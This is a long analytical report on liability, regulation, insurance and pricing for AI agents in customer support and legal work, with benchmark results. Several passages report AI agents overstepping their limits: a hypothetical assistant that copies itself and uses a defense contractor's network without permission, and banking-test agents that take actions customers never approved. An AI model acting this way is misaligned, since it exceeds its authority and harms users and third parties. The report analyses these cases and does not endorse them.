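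A supplier's liability for an agent depends partly on what the agent was sold to do. If a pharmacy uses a parcel-tracking agent to answer patients' questions about medicines and it recommends a dangerous dose, the supplier can argue that the pharmacy chose a use the supplier never offered. A supplier that advertises its agent for any office task, including health questions, cannot make that argument. A narrow product can therefore be easier to defend, even if it acts with complete autonomy within its limits.

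Liability is also harder to assign when general agents hire other agents, because the victim may not know whom to sue. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a user who accepts an assistant's offer to speed up the home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission, and nobody can establish which AI approved the connection. Arbel and his coauthors want the law to connect every action to a responsible person, but they doubt that this would be enough, since agents may cause harm without telling anyone. They propose "algorithmic corporations", which people would own and AI systems would run, with assets that a court could seize. This is a solution for swarms of long-running agents, and a shop with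 one support agent and a log of its refunds doesn't need it because the shop already knows which company to contact.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes furthest in setting written rules on these questions. EU countries must adopt it into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date. The final text from the Council of the EU treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were careful. A company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on an agent counts as one, even if another company built the agent. The developer of a defective base model can also be liable, but not if the fault lies in the design of the agent that uses it. If several companies are liable, the victim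 can claim the full amount from any of them.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. Money that a customer loses through an agent's bad purchase doesn't count by itself, nor does a company's loss from a bad contract clause. The directive therefore matters much more for an agent that gives medical advice than for one that handles refunds.

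A narrow purpose helps a supplier under the directive, but labelling an agent as narrow is not enough, because courts have to consider any reasonably foreseeable use. A supplier whose parcel agent will obviously get questions about the parcels' contents should probably block the dangerous ones. The rules on modification offer more protection. A company becomes the manufacturer if it changes a product's purpose in a way that the original risk assessment didn't cover, increases the danger and then puts the product into use, provided the original manufacturer had no control over the change. A supplier with a narrow risk assessment could use this rule against a customer who greatly expands the agent's job. The rule would be less useful to a supplier that sells an agent for everything, because it has foreseen nearly every use. Courts have yet to test this reading.

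The EU's AI Act regulates models and uses separately. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must manage "systemic" risks (those of large-scale harm). The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how developers following the Act's code of practice should assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking those risks. These duties apply to the developer even if every product built on the model is narrow.

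Whether the Act's high-risk duties apply depends on what a system is for. They cover eight areas, including hiring and credit decisions, and require risk management, good data and human oversight. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed these duties by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. The duties cover a general agent that its supplier offers for screening job applicants, but not a parcel agent. Within the eight areas, the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. The oversight duty limits autonomy directly by requiring that people can supervise and stop the system, but it generally doesn't require them to approve every step.

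EU lawmakers disagree about whether to adopt new AI liability rules. The European Commission withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules, about the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split over new rules among the parties that support the Commission's president.

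The US Congress has passed none of the main bills its members have proposed on advanced AI. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Under such a rule, restricting what an agent can access would help a developer more than advertising a narrow purpose, which would help little because the rule covers actions that nobody intended.

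| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Is a narrow use cheaper to defend? |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Covers products placed on the market after December 9 | Somewhat, if the supplier enforces the limits |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | In force | No, the duties follow the model |
| AI Act: high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for some products | Yes, if the use is outside the listed areas |
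| US SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Only if narrow permissions prevent harm |

### Contracts and the deployer who checks too little

Large deployers use contracts to pass legal duties back to their suppliers. JPMorgan Chase's *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws* (February 2026) states that suppliers' systems must meet the requirements that the bank relies on for its own compliance. A supplier may also offer an indemnity, which is a promise to pay if someone sues the customer. A small shop has less bargaining power and may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

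Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability, for example at one year's fees. Suppose a shop's agent resolves 80,000 conversations a year at $0.99 each, so the shop pays $79,200. If a fault in the software makes the agent approve $400,000 of bad refunds, the shop recovers at most $79,200 under such a cap and loses at least $320,800. The cap binds only the companies that signed the contract. ActuIA notes that under the EU directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract clause to limit its liability to an injured person.

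A company that bears only part of the harm has too little reason to prevent it. Catalini and colleagues derive this result from a model in which checking gets more expensive as a deployer does more of it. A deployer keeps adding checks until

cost of one more check = share of the harm it bears × harm that the check prevents

Society would be best off if the deployer were liable for 100% of the harm its agent's errors cause. At any lower share the deployer checks too few outputs, and at zero it checks none. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of an agent's outputs are wrong and each error does $500 of harm, an average of $10 per output. Some outputs take much longer to check than others, and the cost of a check is spread evenly between $0 and $20.

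| Share of harm the deployer bears | Outputs it checks | Deployer's cost per output | Total cost per output, including harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50%, those that cost up to $10 to check | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 30% | 15%, those that cost up to $3 | $2.78 | $8.73 |
| 0% | None | $0 | $10.00 |

The deployer that bears 30% of the harm saves $4.72 per output compared with one that bears all of it, while everyone else loses $5.95. This saving lets the deployer charge less than a more careful competitor. Catalini and colleagues expect this to create a "lemons market", in which buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work and so won't pay extra for checked work. They also point out that one company's checking produces tools and safety knowledge that help others. Full liability for its own errors would not compensate a company for that benefit.

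Their remedy is to increase the deployer's share through strict liability, compulsory insurance or similar rules, which would make it spend more on checks. But the deployer in their model chooses only how many agents to use and how much to check. A real deployer can also remove the agent's riskiest permissions, which may be much cheaper than hiring reviewers. Higher liability could then lead to a narrower agent with just as much autonomy over its remaining tasks. Liability can also be too high. If damages exceeded the actual harm, a deployer would pay for checks that cost more than they were worth, or keep people on work that an agent does better.

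### What insurers can price

Insurance could make large losses bearable, but many American insurers are starting to exclude losses involving AI. Standard exclusions for generative AI have been available for general liability policies since January 2026, according to *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026). By August there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force, and *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that no admitted product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer under state-regulated terms, replaced the missing cover. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. Most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming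 AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) warns that this could lead to disputes over claims.

A blanket AI exclusion in an insurance policy makes errors more expensive for the deployer but doesn't reward caution. A shop that requires staff to approve each of its agent's refunds loses the same cover as one that lets its agent spend without limit. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, wants a more nuanced approach and expects broad exclusions to cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

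To price the risk, an insurer would need to estimate how often an agent fails and how much each failure costs. Both are easier to estimate for a bounded task. Suppose a supplier has records of 10,000 refunds, of which 200 were wrong. The true error rate is then probably between 1.7% and 2.3%. If each error costs $40, the expected loss is between 69 and 91 cents per refund, and an insurer could reasonably charge about a dollar.

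Now suppose the 10,000 records come from a general agent that did 200 kinds of work, 50 times each. If it made one error in 50 attempts at one kind of work, its true error rate for that work could plausibly be from 0.05% to over 10%. Even at a loss of only $40 per error, the expected loss per task would be between 2 cents and more than $4. In practice, the insurer wouldn't know the loss per error either, because the same agent might send an email and sign a lease. The insurer could pool some evidence across similar kinds of work, but the customer might also give the agent a kind of work with no record at all.

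Even a narrow agent can be hard to price for insurance, because past claims are a weaker guide after its base model changes and failures may happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of a $400,000 loss. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never have more than 20, or $8 million in losses. If all the shops use the same model and a bad update affects them at once, it has a 1% chance per year of losing $400 million. The average loss is $4 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second. A daily limit on the refunds an agent can issue reduces the possible loss, while just advertising the agent as narrow does not.

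### Selling autonomy with a guarantee

Customers may let an agent work with less supervision if its supplier can insure the results. Suppose an error would cost a shop $300 and the shop fears that the agent is wrong 2% of the time. Its expected loss is $6 per output, so it pays an employee $5 to check each one. The supplier knows from thousands of other shops that the error rate is only 0.5%, which means an expected loss of $1.50. It can offer to cover all losses for $2.50 per output. The shop then drops the check and saves $2.50, while the supplier expects to earn $1. The shop can believe the supplier's error rate because the supplier must cover the extra losses if the true rate is higher.

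The offer works because the supplier has better information. If the true error rate were 2%, the guarantee would have to cost more than $6, and the shop would keep its employee. Even when both sides agree on the risk, a shop that would go bankrupt after losing $400,000 may gladly pay more than its expected loss for a guarantee. Either way, the supplier needs enough capital to pay claims, which favors large companies. Outcome pricing alone protects the customer much less, because a supplier that charges only for resolved conversations may lose 99 cents on a mistake that costs its customer thousands of dollars.

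Catalini and colleagues predict that suppliers will increasingly sell an "indemnified outcome", a result with a promise to pay if it is wrong. They think suppliers have an advantage over traditional insurers because they can watch their agents' behavior in real time, while insurers rely mostly on past claims. Suppliers and insurers can also cooperate. In February 2026, ElevenLabs launched an insured voice agent after it obtained a certificate from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which tested the agent in simulated attacks to estimate its risks. Insured agents are therefore already on the market, but one launch is little evidence of how much more freedom customers will give them.

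Insurance can make customers less careful, since a shop with full cover has no financial reason to catch bad refunds. An insurer could reasonably set conditions in response, such as a maximum refund, a complete log, or a ban on connecting the agent to new systems. The customer could then remove the human approvals but would have to keep the agent's job narrow. A general agent could be insured in the same way if its supplier covered a few of its tasks and left the customer to bear the risk of the rest.

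### Fewer permissions or more approvals

Liability can slow autonomy or only narrow an agent's scope, depending on how the risk is spread across its work. Suppose a support agent takes 1,000 actions a day. For 990 of them, such as looking up orders and approving small refunds, the expected liability is one cent each. The other ten are promises about compensation, at $20 each. The total is $209.90 a day, and moving those ten actions to staff removes 95% of it. The agent still takes 99% of the actions without approval, and the deployer has little reason to involve staff in the rest.

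Restricting a few kinds of action would not remove most of the danger from an agent that interprets medical scans, because any scan could hide a serious illness. If the clinic bears the cost of errors and can't insure against them, it needs a doctor to check every scan until the agent becomes reliable enough or can identify the few scans that need a doctor. Professional rules can have the same effect, as they do for lawyers, who remain responsible for what they file in court. Liability limits autonomy most in this kind of work, even when the agent is very narrow.

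## What do companies buy for customer support?

The AI agents that companies buy for customer support are typically highly autonomous but handle narrow, short tasks. Companies can also buy AI that drafts replies for employees, or keep relying on people, often in countries with lower wages.

### One refund from start to finish

Suppose a customer tells a shop that a $40 lamp arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The agent has to verify the customer's identity, so it asks for an order number and sends a code to the email address on the account. ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide*, based partly on a survey of 207 US organizations, estimates that US contact centers spend $12.3 billion a year verifying callers' identities manually.

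The agent then looks up the order and searches the shop's policy, which in this example allows refunds for damage if the customer sends a photo within 30 days. It asks for the photo and calls the refund tool. The shop has set a $250 limit in the tool, so a customer who persuades the model to try a larger refund still won't get one. The money goes back to the original card, which makes fraud less attractive.

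If the lamp arrived 45 days ago, the policy doesn't allow a refund. A shop that wants people to handle refusals has the agent summarize the case and pass it to an employee. Contact centers use "containment" for the share of calls that an automated system resolves without a person. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) point out in *VAmoS Bench* that the right outcome is sometimes a refusal or a redirect. A shop that pushes for maximum containment may therefore give customers worse service.

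### Paying for the result

Under outcome pricing, the shop pays only for results, but suppliers define those results differently. In the table, Intercom's terms come from Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, and Salesforce's price comes from its *Agentforce Pricing*. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives Salesforce's rules as explained by its product head for service agents. Sierra, which sells support agents to large companies, describes its terms in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*.

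| Supplier | Price | When the buyer pays | When the buyer usually doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (Fin) | $0.99 | The customer confirms the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help | The customer asks for a person |
| Salesforce (Help Agent) | $2 | After at least two turns, the customer neither asks for a person nor leaves negative feedback | The customer goes to a person and leaves no positive feedback |
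| Sierra | Negotiated privately | The agent meets criteria agreed with that buyer | The case is unresolved or goes to a person |

Salesforce also sells credits, which cost 10 cents for each action the agent takes. In its example, an agent answering a customer's question about an order takes two actions, identifying the customer and retrieving the order, for 20 cents. A refund might need two more, checking the policy and issuing the money, which would bring the total to 40 cents. The buyer pays this whether or not the agent succeeds, so credits are cheaper than the $2 fee if the agent resolves more than 20% of such requests. At a 70% success rate, outcome pricing costs an average of $1.40 per request, a dollar more than credits. Part of that dollar covers data queries, which can cost extra under credits, and the rest pays Salesforce to bear the risk that the agent fails.

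### The saving, including the cases staff still handle

ContactBabel puts the average US support call at $7.20, which is 23% more than a web chat, so a chat costs about $5.85. If an agent resolves 60 of 100 chats and staff handle the other 40 as before, the shop saves

60 × (cost of a human-handled chat − fee)

The average cost of a chat is a poor estimate of that cost because AI agents mostly resolve easy chats. The forum post *Where will call center workers go* gives a range of $2 to $10 for a call that a person handles, and $2 is a reasonable guess for simple work done abroad.

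| What a person would have cost per resolved chat | Saving per 100 chats at $0.99 | Saving per 100 chats at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $5.85, the US average | $291.60 | $231 |
| $3, an easier case | $120.60 | $60 |
| $2, cheap offshore labor | $60.60 | $0 |

Handovers to staff can add to the bill. Intercom charges 99 cents when Fin follows a procedure that the buyer set up to end in a handover, but nothing when Fin hands over under a rule that applies to the whole account. A shop that sends 40 large refunds to staff could therefore pay $39.60 or nothing, depending on which way it set up the handover.

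Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises support managers, expects an AI resolution to cost more than $3 by 2030, which is more than many offshore workers cost per resolution. It cites data center costs, harder cases and an end to suppliers' subsidized prices. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) predicts that the cost of "raw intelligence" will fall, though Sierra also wants to charge for the value of the result regardless of computing costs. If Sierra is right about computing and can keep its prices up, buyers could pay more for something that costs less to produce. Competition makes it harder to keep prices up, since Intercom already charges half as much as Salesforce and has a specialized model that is cheap to run.

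### What counts as resolved

The suppliers count most silent customers as satisfied. Intercom calls this an "assumed resolution", and Sher confirms that it includes a customer who gets an answer, is frustrated and leaves. Fin is supposed to detect frustration and hand the customer over without charge, but it can miss the frustration. If a Salesforce customer goes quiet after a couple of turns, the case counts as resolved after two hours in chat or ten minutes on the phone. When Martin asked whether that includes someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Salesforce replied that it cannot know what the person does next.

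A wrong answer can easily pass these tests. The Air Canada chatbot that misled Jake Moffatt about bereavement fares would probably have earned a fee, since Moffatt believed it and booked the flights. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund would also earn a fee if the customer gives up. Outcome pricing gives the supplier a reason to finish conversations without involving human staff, which doesn't always help the customer.

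Intercom cancels the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation for help, even in a later billing period. But many people call instead. ContactBabel found that 25% of callers had already tried and failed to solve their problem online. If ten of the shop's 60 "resolved" customers call, at $7.20 each, the calls cost $72. The shop then loses $12 instead of saving $60 on easier cases at a $2 fee.

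A buyer can check for this by counting the customers who contact it again within a week through any channel. It could also send a random tenth of new requests straight to staff and compare repeat contacts, refunds and later purchases between the two groups. This would show what the agent adds, which a resolution rate can't. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* predicts haggling over definitions, and a buyer with its own figures could negotiate better.

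Suppliers' resolution rates need the same caution. Salesforce reports that its agent resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site, where the company wrote both the documents and the software customers were asking about. ContactBabel's survey found that only 18% of web chats at US organizations involved no human agent, up from 6% in 2020. These figures measure different things, because the survey includes companies with old chatbots or none, but 18% is a better guide to how much web chat the typical company has automated.

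### How agents do on support tests

The most widely used tests of support agents come from the tau-bench family, which Sierra created and others also run. An AI model plays a customer with a goal, such as moving a flight, and the agent has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. *τ-bench* suits the study of failures because, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains, support work naturally leads agents to give wrong information, break policy, misunderstand the customer or leave a transaction unfinished.

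Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the tests into Japanese and repaired the roughly 10% of airline and retail tasks that were still invalid. The table combines their results with those of Artificial Analysis.

| Work | Test | Best score |
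|---|---|---|
| Fixing mobile phone problems | Original, in English | 99.1%, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 |
| Airline bookings | Repaired, in Japanese | 90.7%, Claude Fable 5 |
| Shop orders | Repaired, in Japanese | 85.1%, Qwen3.5-397B |
| Banking | Original, in English | 51.3%, Qwen3.8 Max |

The shop test is closest to the lamp refund, and its scores understate what the agents can do. The model GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 attempts. Yano and colleagues used another AI model to attribute the failures, with 36 attributed to the simulated customer, four to the test and only 23 to the agent, an agent error rate of 6.7%. If every error were a wrong approval that lost the whole refund, a $5 human check would be worthwhile only for refunds above about $74. A shop with this agent could still approve the $40 lamp refund automatically, but a $250 limit for automatic approval would be too high.

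Banking is much harder because the agent also has to find the rules. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) describes a collection of 698 documents. An average task requires about 19 of them and nine or ten tool calls. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and wants a higher credit limit, and the agent has to notice that the two policies interact and handle the requests in the right order. Even when Sierra gave agents the relevant documents at the test's launch in March 2026, the best passed only about 40% of tasks. Some agents made the right changes and then added others that the customer hadn't approved, such as filing a fraud dispute while ordering a replacement card.

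Sierra also measured how often an agent passes the same task on all four tries. GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of banking tasks on a single try and 20.6% on all four. If its chance of success were the same for every task, it would pass all four tries on only about 2% of tasks. Its successes are therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and a bank that can identify them could let the agent handle only those.

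Phone calls are the most expensive support channel, so automating them would save the most money. In *τ-Voice*, GPT-5 completed 85% of tasks in text, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% even with clear audio. Barres, one of the benchmark's creators, reported in May 2026 that voice agents had closed most of the gap with text models that don't reason before they answer. Buyers that rejected phone agents in 2025 have good reason to test them again.

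### Klarna's cuts and rehiring

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a buyer that automated too much of its customer support. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's support chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

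Klarna kept the assistant, though, and later in 2025 estimated that it did the work of more than 850 full-time agents. The company had reversed its decision about customers' access to human agents but continued to automate. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public when it reported its satisfaction figures, and Siemiatkowski's later remarks are another reason to doubt them.

The original figures also suggest that most of the chats were simple. If a full-time agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents work 6.7 million minutes a month, or just under three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Two-thirds of the chats may therefore have accounted for much less than two-thirds of the work.

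Researchers have better evidence on AI that helps support staff than on AI that replaces them. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant gradually, so the economists could compare workers with and without it. The assistant raised issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, and less experienced workers gained the most. Customers were also less likely to ask for a manager. A company worried about quality can buy this more modest improvement and keep a person responsible for every reply.

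### Fewer call center jobs, except where there are more

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) finds that the number of call center workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year over year for eight straight quarters, after no such declines in the previous 62. The decline started in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call center jobs grew along with other office work before ChatGPT's launch, but stalled or declined afterward while other office work kept growing. This makes a general economic slowdown a less likely explanation.

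In the Philippines, by contrast, contact center and business process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The figures come from the industry's association and include back-office work. The article's author, economist J.C. Punongbayan, cautions that companies can eliminate some jobs while adding others, and that hiring might have been stronger without AI.

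AI may be helping to move the work abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labor is easier to trade across countries when language is less of a barrier. An American company that wants cheaper support can then choose between an AI agent and a Filipino worker with an AI assistant. The second option would move jobs from the United States to Manila.

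A 5.3% decline is also small enough to have happened without autonomous agents. If the amount of work stayed the same, a 15% increase in issues resolved per hour would let a call center cut its staff by 13%. We therefore can't tell from the employment figures whether companies are buying autonomous agents or tools that assist human staff. Resolution rates have reached 70% at some companies, but the industry has so far lost far less than 70% of its jobs. Gartner (2025) predicts that no Fortune 500 company will have eliminated human customer service entirely by 2028, which seems likely, since each company would need to keep only a few people for the prediction to hold.

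### More kinds of work, or longer tasks?

Support agents are taking on more kinds of work. Intercom now offers Fin for sales and online shopping, and charges $9.99 when Fin finds a prospect who meets the buyer's criteria and directs that person to a sales call, a trial or a sign-up page. Salesforce's agent can schedule appointments and update orders. Sierra charges for prevented cancellations and extra sales, and wants its agents to complete mortgage applications and process insurance claims.

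Suppliers have an obvious reason to expand what support agents do. Resolving a question is worth at most what an employee would have cost, perhaps $6, while keeping a subscriber may be worth hundreds. Buyers have a reason too, because once an agent can identify a customer and open the account, letting it change a delivery address takes little extra work. But launches and price lists mainly show what suppliers want to sell. The share of Fin's revenue that comes from $9.99 prospects, or the number of shops that let it change accounts, would be stronger evidence of demand. These additions all concern a company's dealings with its customers, so they don't bring a support agent closer to doing unrelated work such as payroll.

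Agents for longer tasks are at an earlier stage. In July 2026 Sierra launched Horizon, whose agents make calls and send texts over weeks or months to arrange loan refinancing, insurance sales and medical approvals, according to Sacra. The agents spend most of that time waiting. For example, twelve one-minute texts and three ten-minute calls over two months would take a person 42 minutes, so an agent doing that work has a horizon of under an hour, measured in human working time.

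Outcome pricing may favor short tasks because long ones are harder to bill for. Sierra writes in *Outcomemaxxing* that outcome pricing works only where the software is highly autonomous and clearly responsible for the result. A refund that an agent completes in four minutes meets both conditions. But a homeowner who refinances after two months of messages with an agent may also have talked to a loan officer or noticed that interest rates had fallen, so the lender could reasonably dispute the fee. These conditions also give a supplier that wants to be paid for results a reason to remove people from the task.

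## What do law firms and legal departments buy?

Law firms and legal departments mostly buy AI that can work through long documents but leaves a lawyer to approve the result. Under professional rules, the lawyer remains responsible for the work no matter how much of it the software did. A supplier can't take over that responsibility by charging for outcomes.

### One contract from first reading to sign-off

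Suppose a company wants to buy software, and the seller sends its 40-page contract. The company's lawyers have a playbook, which lists the terms they prefer and the concessions they will accept. An agent extracts the clauses the playbook covers, compares them with the playbook, and finds that the seller has limited its liability to six months' fees, while the playbook lists two years' fees. It proposes new wording as a tracked change, which lawyers call a redline. A lawyer then accepts or rejects the edits and approves the contract.

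| Step | Quick to check | Requires redoing the work |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Whether a quoted clause is in the contract | Whether the agent missed a clause |
| Comparison | Whether six months is less than two years | Whether a definition elsewhere changes what the clause means |
| Proposed edits | Whether the new wording matches the playbook | Whether it fits the rest of the contract |
| Sign-off | Whether anyone has dealt with every flagged clause | Whether the deal is acceptable as a whole |

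Clauses that a tool misses are the hardest problem because the lawyer has nothing to check. In February 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, asked legal tools to extract the warranty disclaimers from a document that contained three. Every tool found at least one, but none found all three. Comparison poses similar problems. In *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don't* (2026), Daniel Lewis, chief executive of the contract-review supplier LegalOn, lists thresholds, cross-references and missing terms among the difficulties.

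Edits are easier to see but still need judgment. In the Vals AI test, the tools often inserted standard text when the task called for careful changes to the existing clause. Microsoft's newer contract tool does better, but Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, reports that more than 1,800 early users kept only roughly seven in ten of its nearly 100,000 edits. That is only about two edits per user per week over six months, so most users were probably just trying it out.

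Suppose the lawyer would need 120 minutes to review the software contract by hand. With the agent, the lawyer spends 20 minutes checking the agent's quotations, comparisons and edits, 10 minutes making the final decision, and 45 minutes reading the whole contract for missed clauses and awkward definitions. The review takes 75 minutes, or 30 if the lawyer skips the full reading.

At $400 an hour, the full reading costs $300. By the earlier rule for dropping checks, a 2% chance of catching a mistake justifies the $300 if the mistake would cost the company $100,000, but not if it would cost $5,000, as it might in a routine confidentiality agreement. A company could sensibly have a lawyer read its important contracts in full and only skim the routine ones.

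### Why a lawyer still approves the work

Each American state regulates its own lawyers, mostly with rules based on a model from the American Bar Association (ABA). The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand the law and the tools they use. The duty of supervision makes them responsible for work they delegate to junior lawyers, assistants and outside services. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the ABA applied these duties to generative AI. It advised that how much lawyers must check the output depends on the tool and the task, but that they can't hand over their professional judgment.

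These duties don't require a lawyer to approve every step. In one sample task from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, an agent must go through the contracts of a company that is up for sale, find every clause that restricts a change of owner, and write a report for the deal team. A lawyer may see only the report, so the agent can complete a chain of steps and take on longer tasks while a person keeps the final approval.

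Courts enforce the duty to check most visibly when lawyers cite cases that don't exist. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a passenger suing the airline over an injury cited six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They stood by the decisions after the airline couldn't find them. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

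Such cases are now common. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of them. According to the legal software supplier Vaquill, it listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. So it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

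Penalties vary widely. One judge imposed a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course on using AI, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A federal judge in New York ended a case over a lawyer's false citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, Law360 reports in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. On November 24, 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer, partly for being dishonest about citing four invented cases. The lawyer had also neglected clients and made false statements to courts, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

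A lawyer can confirm that a case exists in a minute, but has to read it to check that it supports the argument. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a filing were invented, though the cases were real. The lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, and the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

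Some courts now explicitly require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites one such rule change.

A signature doesn't prove that anyone checked the work, though. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware brief with invented authorities. The local lawyer reported receiving the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken conduct rules but sanctioned only the other two. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) asks when agents will be good enough for a lawyer to check their work only quickly. The ABA's flexible standard could allow lighter checks as agents become more reliable, so lawyers might still approve the work long after doing so stops taking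 them much time.

### How legal AI does on tests

The February 2025 test compared legal products with lawyers who didn't know they were part of a study. The table gives Vals AI's results for Harvey and CoCounsel, the legal assistant from the publisher Thomson Reuters. For most tasks, the score is the share of required points an answer contained.

| Task | Lawyers | Harvey | CoCounsel |
|---|---|---|---|
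| Extracting clauses and data | 71.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% | 89.6% |
| Summarizing a document | 50.3% | 72.1% | 77.2% |
| Redlining | 79.7% | 65.0% | Not entered |
| Analyzing court transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% | Not entered |
| Building a chronology | 80.2% | 80.2% | 78.0% |

The lawyers lost some points for being brief. When asked whether a party could end a contract over a breach, they correctly answered yes but left out that the other party sometimes had time to fix the breach first. Suppliers could also withdraw from any task before publication, which probably made the products look better. The lawyers' lead in redlining is harder to dismiss, because redlining was the task closest to negotiating a contract.

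General assistants soon did about as well as specialist products at legal research. In October 2025, Vals AI gave ChatGPT and three specialist products 200 questions on US law, and all four scored within four points of each other, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The best-known specialists didn't take part, as Legal IT Insider points out in *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so the test doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have matched them.

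Newer tests require finished work. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (November 2026) gives base models 120 private tasks written by Harvey, with folders of documents and tools for reading and editing them. A model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks.

The gap between those two figures comes largely from multiplying probabilities, as in long chains of steps. If a task had 35 criteria and a model met each one 96.3% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 35 about 27% of the time. On average it would miss only 1.3 criteria. A lawyer could fix one or two faults quickly, but might have to check all 35 criteria to find them.

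Artificial Analysis runs Harvey's tasks with an added rule that work gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning an invented claim that would mislead the reader on a substantive point. The table shows four of the models at their highest settings.

| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | $7.33 |
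| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 | $6.35 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 | $3.43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | $39.84 |

Muse Spark met the most criteria of the four but made more than one misleading claim per task. A lawyer using it would have to check every statement against the documents, which could take longer than fixing a few omissions in GPT-6.2 Astra's report. Cost matters much less, because at $400 an hour, the $7.33 for Astra for Law equals about 66 seconds of a lawyer's time. A better model is therefore worth buying if it saves even a few minutes.

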